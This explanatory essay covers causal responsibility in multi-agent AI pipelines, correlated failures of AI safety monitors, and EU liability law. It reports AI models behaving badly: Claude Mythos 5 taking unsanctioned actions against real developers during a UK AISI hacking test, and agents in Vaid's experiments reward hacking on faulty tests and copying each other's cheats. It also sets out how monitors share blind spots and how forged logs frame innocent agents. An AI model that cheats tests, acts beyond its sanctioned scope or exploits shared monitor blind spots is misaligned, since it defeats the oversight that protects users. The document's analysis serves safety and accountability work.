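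Du and Chen report that 95–98 per cent of the failures on maths problems had joint causes, but one of their three sets falls below that range. Their counts are 56 of 57 (98 per cent), 43 of 47 (91 per cent) and 39 of 41 (95 per cent), which total 138 of 145 (95 per cent). In nearly every case, a solver made a mistake and the aggregator failed to apply its rule for combining answers, which would have caught the mistake. A method that names only one culprit would therefore leave out a cause in nearly all of these failures.

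That figure describes this group of agents more than it does AI agents in general. Du and Chen gave the aggregator a duty that would have prevented most failures, so its breach was bound to be a but-for cause of most of those that occurred. A pipeline without such a checker would have fewer joint causes but would also be less safe.

In 300 simulated accidents that had an outside cause and were nobody's fault, Audita never named a culprit. The language-model judges named one in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, a robot started up and struck a worker because a supervisor had not ordered a halt. Audita named only the supervisor, while the judges named an innocent participant in 67 to 100 per cent of runs. The judges did not make this error when Du and Chen included the supervisor among the candidates.

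So part of the judges' trouble came from the way Du and Chen asked the question. The choice of judge also matters. Du and Chen mainly used Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 might well accept that an accident had no culprit. But even a perfect judge that read only the transcript would fail on one type of accident in CulpaBench, because two incidents leave identical transcripts and differ only in whether a second command reached its robot.

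### An answer key from the same theory

Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench is evidence that it applies Halpern's definition correctly. Du and Chen built the benchmark and used the same definition to compute the correct answers. They wrote the answer-checking program separately, which helped them find a bug that made Audita ignore halt commands even when a badly timed halt had caused harm. But the benchmark cannot show that 1/2 is the right score for one of two sufficient commands, and someone who thinks responsibility should be divided differently would mark that answer wrong.

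Duties have a similar effect in the maths experiment, where the answer key assigns responsibility only to agents that breached a duty. Without duties, Audita's error rises from 0.170 to 0.408, the same as that of the much simpler method of removing one step at a time. Most of its advantage over that method therefore comes from using the same rules as the answer key. Its advantage over Shapley values is smaller and depends on the model. When the agents under test used the smallest model, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

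Du and Chen based CulpaBench's simulated accidents on 42 public records of real robot accidents, mostly from American workplace-safety agencies. In 11 of the records the main problem was a single bad command, and in another 11 it was a missing safeguard, such as when nobody had locked a machine before repairs.

None of the 42 accidents was overdetermined, and Du and Chen took the overdetermined cases from legal theory instead. Whenever several things went wrong in an accident, all of them were needed for the harm, so each was a but-for cause. This suggests that the ordinary but-for test would handle most robot accidents. However, a short accident report may omit a second failure because it made no difference to the outcome. For example, it may include a monitor's failure to raise an alarm but leave out that nobody was at the review desk.

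### Who writes the duties

Du and Chen also changed the duty standard while keeping the causal facts the same. The causal scores did not change, but the culpability finding reversed in 69.8 per cent of cases. They conclude that a verdict must include the standard used to reach it.

In the pharmacy case, the parties would therefore argue about the contract rather than the logs. M's failure to flag the dose was a breach if its vendor had promised to flag every dangerous dose, but not if the vendor had promised only to apply the threshold that the pharmacy approved. M scores 1/2 in both cases. A pharmacy that writes the register of duties itself has an interest in the wording, so a court should treat the register as one party's document unless the vendor agreed to it beforehand.

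No register can catch every harmful mistake, because an agent can follow all its duties, reason carefully and still give a harmful wrong answer. Du and Chen prove that no standard applied to the record alone can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every harmful wrong answer. Negligence law clears the careful agent even when its answer causes harm. Strict product liability, the basis of the claims that reached the jury in *Benavides*, may not.

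Du and Chen's definition of culpability also has a gap. An agent is culpable if it breached a duty and has a causal score above zero, but the breach does not have to be the conduct that produced the score. An agent that skipped a required log entry and also passed on an order correctly could meet both conditions, even if the missing entry had nothing to do with the accident. A negligence court would ask whether the accident would have happened without the breach. Audita could test this by replaying the incident with only the breach corrected.

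### Rigged records and rigged accidents

When Du and Chen added forged messages to an unsigned log, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. The same forgeries had no effect when the records were signed. Deletion is harder to stop than forgery, so Audita reports a range when messages are missing. If two commands were each sufficient for the harm and someone deletes one, the score for the other becomes "between 1/2 and 1", and the report identifies whose message is missing.

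An insider can do more damage without altering the record. Suppose a malicious agent causes an accident only if it first receives a routine message from an innocent agent. The accident would not have happened without that message, so the innocent agent is a but-for cause and gets a causal score of 1. In Du and Chen's 600 simulated insider attacks, the innocent agent's score rose to 1 every time.

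Audita identified the attacker each time and never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had breached no duty. This result is the best argument for assessing causation and breach separately. However, the gap in the definition of culpability leaves an agent unprotected if it has committed any breach, so an insider could aim this kind of attack at an agent with a small, unrelated one.

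Audita cannot detect influence that is never recorded. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination to other channels, Audita failed to attribute 0.157 of the responsibility, though it did not assign any of it to the wrong agents. In a company, the unrecorded influence could be the important part. For example, if the pharmacy's manager decided by phone to stop staffing the desk, there would be no signed message recording the decision.

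### What a replay needs

An exact replay requires the same model, settings, software and random numbers as the original run. It also has to run alone on the server, because other jobs can change the rounding inside the model. A company that rents its model over the internet usually cannot arrange this, so it has to rerun the incident many times with and without the suspected cause and compare how often the harm occurs.

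That takes many runs. To limit false findings to 5 per cent with 100 runs of each version, Du and Chen's formula requires a drop about 30 percentage points larger than the smallest effect the investigator wants to count. With 1,000 runs of each, that margin falls to about 9 points. Audita is therefore likely to miss causes with modest effects when it cannot replay exactly.

Large incidents are also slow to analyse, because the computing time roughly doubles with each additional possible cause. An incident with eight possible causes took 0.92 seconds, and one with 14 took 62 seconds. At that rate, one with 30 would take about 47 days. Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or on a company's working systems, and it does not cover harm that builds up gradually, with no clear moment when it occurs.

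For a pipeline like the pharmacy's, the largest gap is in determining what people would have done. An investigator can replay M with a lower threshold but can only guess whether a pharmacist would have read the flag in time.

### Reading a log without rerunning it

Most existing logs cannot be replayed. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed tasks. It tests how well a program can explain a failure from the log alone. The program must name the agent at fault and the decisive step, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as the earliest step whose error ultimately made the system fail.

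In the original study, the best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the right agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the right step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which gives these figures, also describes a later method based on causal inference that found the right step 36.2 per cent of the time. The fixes this method suggested raised task success by an average of 22.4 per cent, which is better evidence that it had found real causes than agreement with a label.

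Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita, without signatures or replay, on the same logs. It named the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time and the right step 32.1 per cent. Three kinds of language-model judge scored 41 to 51 per cent for the agent and 26 to 34 per cent for the step, so without replay Audita has no clear advantage over them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls even frontier models' accuracy at identifying the step "miserable", but it refers to the 2025 study, and newer models may do better.

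The question assumes that each failure has one decisive step, and better models would not fix that. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 per cent of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error and was not the agent labelled responsible. They identified these agents by their role names, so the finding does not prove that speaking up would have helped, but it suggests that many of the labels leave out a safeguard that failed. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several newer benchmarks, including one that assesses failures from more than one perspective.

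*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody should attribute an agent's failure to part of its history without rerunning the agent with that part changed.

### A real incident during testing

Outside a benchmark, replay would have to handle incidents like one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran 122 hacking tests with seven models on two simulated company networks. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project and its developers. The last safeguard was a developer who did not know about the test and refused the code the model offered. AISI says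 no harm resulted.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave the models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to see what the models could do. The internet access was a but-for cause, since no model could have reached anyone outside without it. The Record reported that AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the incident "to some degree".

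In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 acted as it did and draws broader lessons. A replay could test possible explanations by changing one condition at a time.

An investigator could, for example, tell the model that the people it could reach were real and had nothing to do with the test. If it attacked just as often, a misunderstanding about the target probably didn't cause the attacks. Running a different model on the same task would show how much the attacks depended on Mythos 5. But a safe replay would need a simulated internet, and a model that recognised the simulation might not behave as it would in real use.

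Anthropic planned its own assessment of the transcripts from the AISI incident, and in August it drew attention to the set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the incident with three others in which Claude models reached real computer systems. AISI had chosen to connect the models to the internet, whereas in the other three incidents a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator had connected them by accident. The connection played the same causal role in all four.

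Both organisations had a stake in the events they were assessing. For the other three incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and to employees who could share confidential information. This access is a practical substitute for a sealed record that every party holds, although METR still depends on Anthropic to keep the transcripts complete.

Replaying such an incident would produce rates, which a court would need to turn into a finding about one event. Suppose a model attacks in 60 per cent of runs under the original instructions and in 30 per cent under better ones. If the better instructions never provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened, they would have prevented half of the attacks. A claimant who must show that the original instructions were more likely than not a but-for cause would narrowly fail, because the rate would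 have to fall by more than half, however many times the investigator ran the test.

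## Monitors that miss the same things: correlated failures in layered defences

Replaying an incident shows how often the same harm would happen under other conditions. Before any incident, the pharmacy needs to know how often all its safeguards will fail on the same reply. It cannot work this out from the number of safeguards alone, because safeguards can fail together.

The DC-10 airliner had three redundant hydraulic lines, but they all ran through one part of the fuselage. When an accident destroyed that part, the aircraft lost all three at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) calls this the classic example of a common-mode problem. Engineers also use the term common-cause failure, meaning that several parts fail for one shared reason. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, explains that such failures can cancel the benefit of redundancy.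 The nuclear industry has led the work on estimating them since a reactor safety study in 1975.

### Counting the shared misses

Suppose the pharmacy has three monitors, each of which can block a reply by itself and misses 10 per cent of dangerous replies. If the misses are independent, one in a thousand dangerous replies gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses come from one shared cause, such as a brand name that none of the three recognises. That fifth is the beta factor, β. The beta-factor model is the most basic model of common-cause failure, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a PTC software manual. It assumes that when the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails.

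The shared cause makes all three monitors miss 0.2 × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent, of dangerous replies. Each monitor misses another 8 per cent for reasons of its own, and all three miss the same reply this way in 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.05 per cent, of cases. The total is about 2.05 per cent, roughly twenty times the figure for independent monitors.

More generally, if each of *n* monitors misses a share *q* of dangerous replies, the share that all of them miss is about β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)^*n*. The formula ignores the overlap between the two terms, which makes almost no difference here.

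| Monitors, each missing 10% | No shared misses | A fifth shared | Three-fifths shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

When three monitors share a fifth of their misses, a fourth would catch almost nothing that they miss. Halving the shared fraction to a tenth would help much more, because the three monitors would then jointly miss about 1.1 per cent.

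The model is crude, since a real shared cause might defeat two monitors but not the third, and more detailed models estimate each combination separately. But the simple model is enough to show that the pharmacy lacks a value for β. A vendor can measure its own monitor's miss rate, but measuring β requires testing the monitors on the same replies.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with the harm and works down to the failures that could produce it. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every failure below the gate occurs, while under an OR gate one failure is enough. In the pharmacy's original pipeline, harm requires F to fail AND either M OR H to fail.

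Multiplying this out gives two combinations, F with M and F with H. These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that let the harm through. The table lists them for all three designs, with the rate of harm if each safeguard fails on 10 per cent of dangerous replies.

| Pipeline | Minimal cut sets | Harm if failures are independent | Harm if all three share a fifth of their failures |
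|---|---|---|---|
| F alone, or M and H together | {F, M}, {F, H} | 1.9% | About 3% |
| Three independent backups | {F, M, H} | 0.1% | About 2% |
| Two of three votes | {F, M}, {F, H}, {M, H} | 2.8% | About 4% |

With independent failures, the three backups let through one-nineteenth as many dangerous replies as the original pipeline. With a fifth of the failures shared, they let through a little under two-thirds as many. The redesign would have cost the pharmacy the same either way.

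Cut sets closely resemble the sufficient sets in the NESS test. Engineers list them before an accident to see which combinations of failures would be enough to cause one. After an accident, an investigator can cross out every cut set that includes the failure of a safeguard that in fact worked. Any remaining set was sufficient for the harm, given the dangerous reply and the customer who took the dose, and its members are NESS causes, assuming that every failure in the set had its effect. An ordinary fault tree does not record the order of events, so it cannot show whether M's silence pre-empted the empty desk. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that analysing sequences of events usually handles related failures better than a fault tree does.

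A cut set with one member is a single point of failure. None of the three designs seems to have one. But suppose F and M both look up doses in the same database, which has the wrong limit for this painkiller. That error belongs beneath both F and M in the tree. In the original pipeline it is a cut set by itself, because it defeats F and keeps M from flagging the reply to H. It is also a cut set by itself in the vote, where it produces two misses.

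With three independent backups, the same error lets the reply through only if H also misses it. That protection disappears if H checks doses in the same database. An engineer therefore has to draw the tree down to databases, servers and suppliers, because a tree that stopped at F, M and H would not show this problem.

Maintenance also creates single points of failure. While F is off, M and H each become a single point of failure, because either failure is enough for harm. While the review desk is empty, F is the only working protection. A rule against switching F off while the desk was empty would have addressed the accident in the original example.

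Shared causes also matter to the but-for test. When all three monitors miss a reply in the two-of-three vote, no single miss is a but-for cause. But suppose they all missed it because they use the same underlying model, whose developer had left this painkiller out of the training data. If the developer had included it, all three monitors would have voted to block the reply, so the gap in the training data is a but-for cause of the harm. The developer may not have breached any duty, but an investigator who looked only at the monitors would never ask whether it had.

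### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

Many pipelines use one language model to check another, and operators often assume that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

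When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

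Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only modestly. After controlling for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often on Helm than two from different companies, and about 7 points more often on the Hugging Face questions. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

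These percentages measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They are not beta factors, because β depends on how often both are wrong. A monitor that only blocks or releases replies can miss a dangerous one only by releasing it, so two such monitors that both miss it always make the same error. A second test by Kim and colleagues is more relevant. They used one model to mark another's answers, and the marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

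Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when nine judges assessed 39 models. Each judge decided whether written answers were right without seeing the correct ones. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 per cent against 41. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

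Their measure of similarity extends an older one, error consistency, that suits a pair of monitors well:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. If two monitors each catch 90 per cent of dangerous replies independently, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent of them. If they share a fifth of their misses, they agree on about 85 per cent, and *k* is about 0.18. If they share three-fifths, they agree on about 92 per cent, and *k* is about 0.57. So *k* is close to β, while the raw agreement rate is high even when the monitors are independent.

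Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Both groups used models from 2025 or earlier and relied largely on exam-style questions, so neither gives a figure for today's monitors on dangerous medical replies. Their findings still give the pharmacy good reason not to assume that β is zero.

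### Failures that spread from one agent to another

Yellman distinguishes failures with a common external cause from cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes another's. The wrong limit in the database is an external cause. AI agents that read each other's work can also produce cascades.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test. They could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94 per cent of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with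 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work.

If the pharmacy took the 7 per cent as each agent's failure rate and multiplied the three rates together, it would expect all three agents to cheat together about three times in ten thousand. That estimate would be useless once the record contained one instance of cheating.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats but did not stop cheating from spreading. Of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, although nearly every cheat there was labelled "rejected". The reviewer filtered submissions, but rejected cheats stayed where other agents could read them.

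Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents tested alongside the planted ones cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating on the first problem from 30 to 12 per cent after three rounds.

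The agents' behaviour depended a great deal on the model, and also on the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left that sentence out. An instruction given to every agent is a common cause of the kind the beta factor describes.

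These experiments are a reason to test whether monitors copy each other's leniency wherever one monitor can read another's verdicts. They do not show that monitors do this, because the agents in them were doing the work rather than checking it.

People's errors can also depend on software. Suppose H misses 10 per cent of dangerous replies when reading them without M's verdict, but half of those that M has marked as safe. If M misses 10 per cent, together they miss 5 per cent, five times the 1 per cent they would miss if their errors were independent. The complacency that the NTSB found in the Uber test car is a related problem. The pharmacy could reduce the dependence cheaply by hiding M's verdict until H has decided.

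### The monitor that someone switched off

Suppose the pharmacy has two monitors that can each block a reply, and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous ones. A manager carelessly switches off the second to save money. The first then misses a dangerous reply, and a customer is hurt. To recover damages from the pharmacy for switching off the monitor, the customer must show on the balance of probabilities that the second monitor would have caught the reply.

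The second monitor catches 90 per cent of all dangerous replies, but a smaller share of those that the first monitor missed, and this reply is one of them. Its chance of missing such a reply is β + (1 − β)²*q*, the rate at which both monitors miss divided by the rate at which the first does.

| Share of misses in common | Both monitors miss, if both are on | Second would have caught what the first missed | But-for claim |
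|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% | Succeeds |
| 20% | 2.6% | 74% | Succeeds |
| 47% | 5.0% | 50% | On the line |
| 60% | 6.2% | 38% | Fails |

If the second monitor had a 20 per cent chance of missing the reply, it would probably have caught it, so its removal was a but-for cause. If the chance was 60 per cent, it probably would not have caught the reply, and the claim fails. The customer in the second case had worse protection and also has a weaker case against the person who removed the monitor.

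Removing the monitor still did harm at 60 per cent. It raised the share of dangerous replies that got through from 6.2 to 10 per cent, so about 38 in every 100 injuries would not have happened with the monitor on. If every customer had only these averages to rely on, the pharmacy would pay for none of the injuries.

Better monitors could make it harder for harmed customers to prove causation. Two monitors that each miss 2 per cent of harmful replies, and share three-fifths of their misses, together let through 1.2 per cent. Two that each miss 10 per cent and share a fifth let through 2 per cent, so customers are safer with the first pair. But if someone switches off one monitor in that pair, a harmed customer who relies on these averages will lose, because three-fifths of the harmful replies that get past the remaining monitor would have got past the other one too.

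Averages should be used only when there is no better evidence about the particular case. If the pharmacy kept a copy of the second monitor, an expert can run the actual reply through it. A clear result would matter far more than β, whichever side it favoured. It also helps to know why the first monitor missed the reply. If it had crashed, the second would probably have been running normally, with its usual 90 per cent chance of catching the reply. If it did not recognise the drug's name and both monitors used the same list of names, the second would almost certainly have missed the reply too.

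The customer could also claim that the pharmacy was careless in choosing a near-duplicate monitor, as well as in having it switched off. For this claim, the but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the pharmacy had bought a monitor that worked differently, rather than if the near-duplicate had been running. The test is easy to meet if the different monitor would have caught 90 per cent of dangerous replies, regardless of whether the first monitor missed them. Breach is harder to prove, because the customer must show that a careful pharmacy would have noticed the similarity and bought something else. Test results showing that the two monitors kept missing the same replies would be strong evidence of that.

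They would also help the manager, who could argue that switching off a near-duplicate was a reasonable saving. That argument is stronger at 90 per cent than at 60, where the second monitor still stopped more than a third of what the first let through.

### Whether more guards can mean less security

So far, an additional monitor has never made the pipeline worse. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that additional people can. When American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001, he warned that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan gives the three reasons in *How a System Backfires*. A larger force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers. Guards may also shirk because they expect colleagues to act. The third reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel safer.

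Norman's example of shirking is the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though the crash alone cannot show whether fewer would have done better.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) re-examines the numbers in Sagan's model of shirking, in which one guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The chance that at least one guard succeeds rises to 84 per cent with two guards, then falls to 56 per cent with five and zero with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. The chance of success then reaches about 92 per cent with five guards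 and declines slowly as more are added. With a 5 per cent reduction, it approaches 100 per cent and stays there for any force of realistic size.

Nobody had public data on which curve was right. Bunn also pointed out that having more guards can help, because guards who think they can win are less likely to run away, and there can be enough of them to require two people to be present for critical tasks.

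Engineers objected more broadly. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to guarding nuclear sites. Yellman thought the article Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, called unqualified criticism of redundancy misguided. They calculated how the value of redundancy depends on its cost and on how common shared failures are, and concluded that engineers would do better to reduce the shared causes.

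Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supports part of each side's case. Adding guards backfired when infiltration grew faster than managers' ability to control it. Shirking only wasted effort and made infiltration worse, and overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. But the simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so it does not measure how strong these effects are at a real site.

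The pharmacy's risk depends on how similar the monitors are. Suppose H reads every reply independently after one monitor, and each misses 10 per cent, so 1 per cent get past both. If the pharmacy adds a second monitor that shares three-fifths of its misses with the first, the two monitors together miss 6.2 per cent. H reduces that to about 0.6 per cent if H stays as careful as before. If H relaxes and misses more than about 16 per cent, the pharmacy is worse off than it was with one monitor. If the second monitor were fully independent, the pharmacy would be no worse off even if H stopped reading.

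So Sagan's warning is most serious where the new layer resembles an old one. It applies to software too, because the people who run it can become less careful. M's vendor, for example, may raise M's alarm threshold because it expects F to catch whatever M misses.

### Designing layers to fail separately

The leaderboard results suggest that using different brands is a weak form of diversity. Layers that use different information are probably better. The pharmacy could add a simple program that extracts the dose from each reply and compares it with a printed limit. Even if that program missed 30 per cent of dangerous replies, it would reduce the joint miss rate to 3 per cent, provided its misses were independent of the first monitor's. It would therefore help more than a second language model that missed only 10 per cent but shared three-fifths of its misses with the first, which would reduce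 the joint rate to 6.2 per cent.

Managers buy identical parts because they are cheaper to design. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, weighed this trade-off for NASA's twin Mars rovers. A second identical spacecraft can have the same design errors as the first, but it still generally lowers the chance that the whole mission fails. The pharmacy might reasonably keep a duplicate monitor to cover crashes, as long as it doesn't rely on the duplicate to catch unfamiliar drug names.

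Each layer should write its own log, which the other layers cannot read while they are deciding. Vaid's agents copied cheats from a shared record even after a reviewer had rejected those cheats. In one experiment, a fresh agent that received only its predecessor's notes cheated on a new problem 39 per cent of the time, close to the 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. Separate logs also help after an accident, because investigators, who should be able to read all of them, can see what each layer decided on its own.

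Every safeguard needs a named owner, and so does anything that several safeguards share, because people shirk most easily when a task belongs to everyone. F, M and H might each have an owner while nobody is responsible for the dose database, even though a fault in it could defeat all three. Owners should also hear about safeguards that get in people's way, since Norman warns that the most dedicated workers will disable whatever stops them from finishing their work.

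When one layer fails, its owner should ask whether the same cause has affected the others. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, accounts for this possibility in its risk estimates. If inspectors find a deficiency in one component that could have affected all the redundant components in the system, analysts raise both the probability that this component fails and the probability that they all fail together. The added chance of a joint failure is often a large part of the risk.

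Finally, the pharmacy should test each layer with the others turned off, on a copy of the pipeline that no customer can reach. In normal operation F blocks most dangerous replies before they reach M or H, so a broken monitor can go unnoticed for months. Bunn recommends that people outside the guard force design the tests of guards, because guards are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking. This is also a reason to have outsiders test monitors.

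The testers should give every layer the same replies and record which dangerous ones each layer misses. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of 1,000 dangerous replies will miss about 100. If a second monitor catches about 74 of those, the two share roughly a fifth of their misses. If it catches only about 38, they share three-fifths. The pharmacy should keep the results and a copy of each version it tests, including any monitor it later switches off.

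## European Union law: full liability to the victim and reporting of incidents

The companies that test monitors usually keep the results to themselves, so an injured customer may not know that two monitors had the same blind spot. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability gives claimants a way to get such evidence and, in some cases, requires courts to presume causation. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

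The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed a gap between the directive and the 1985 rules. The directive originally covered products launched "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules were to cover only products launched before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself.

Liability under the directive is strict, as it was for the claims against Tesla that reached the jury. A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

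### Who can be liable for software

Software is a product under the directive, even if customers only use it over the internet. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts their own name on it. A pharmacy that offers a chatbot under its own brand is therefore probably a manufacturer, even if it bought the whole system.

The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the final product defective and the final manufacturer built it in or agreed to its use. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer too.

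Suppose the pharmacy offers the chatbot under its own brand and builds in F and M, which it buys from two vendors. It hires a contractor to maintain F, and a staffing company employs H.

| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Manufacturer of the chatbot, including the components it built in |
| F's vendor | Component manufacturer, but F worked whenever it was on |
| Contractor who left F off | Outside the directive if it only did maintenance |
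| M's vendor | Component manufacturer, liable if M's threshold made the chatbot defective |
| Staffing company and H | Outside the directive |

The contractor, the staffing company and H may still be liable for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place. The same is true of a deployer (a company that uses an AI system in its work) whose only role in the pipeline is to employ the reviewer. If the pharmacy ran a chatbot under another company's brand and supplied only the pharmacist, the customer would have to sue the pharmacy under national law, without the directive's rules that make proof easier.

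Courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot that gives a wrong dose is a defective product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The chatbot's maker might argue that the dose is only information. The directive's recitals, the numbered explanations at its front, exclude information such as the contents of an e-book. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper was not a defective product, although its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The customer has a stronger argument than the newspaper reader had, because a chatbot generates its advice as it runs and, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution".

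### When a missed reply is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts ask what the public at large can expect, not what the particular customer expected. They consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, the other products it will work with, and any ability to keep learning after sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A developer facing a product claim therefore has little room to use a learning system's unpredictability as an excuse.

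One of the listed circumstances directly concerns safeguards. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", the court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and F and M are similar products.

That does not make every miss a defect, because nobody can expect a filter to catch everything. If M normally catches 90 per cent of dangerous replies, one miss of an unusually worded reply proves little. A threshold so high that M misses an obvious overdose is much stronger evidence of a defect. Choosing the threshold carefully is not a defence. A notice that some replies may get through doesn't protect the vendor either, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

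The existence of a better product does not by itself prove that a product is defective. A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. That defence would not have covered Tesla's argument that no 2019 car would have braked in time, because the limitation was already known.

M's vendor would have a defence if the pharmacy had ordered the high threshold, because a component maker is not liable for defects that result from the final manufacturer's instructions. The pharmacy would be liable. If the vendor had chosen the threshold itself, a contract limiting its liability would not affect the customer's claim.

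The pharmacy is in a weaker position over F. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect resulted from software or a software update within its control. Here, the pharmacy's own contractor had switched F off for an update.

### Getting the logs

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, a defendant may have to create a document by compiling material it already holds.

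The customer could ask M's vendor for the history of the threshold, and the pharmacy for that night's logs and any tests of the monitors on the same replies. But the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if the customer has not sued the staffing company, they can obtain its rotas only through national procedure. Those rotas may be the best evidence of who was at the desk.

A court must presume that the product was defective in three situations:

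- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes lacking a log that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable or ordinary use.

The first presumption gives companies a reason to keep their records. But it does not establish causation, so a missing log helps the customer with only part of the claim.

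### When a court presumes causation

If the customer has established a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. An overdose is a typical result of a monitor not flagging dangerous doses.

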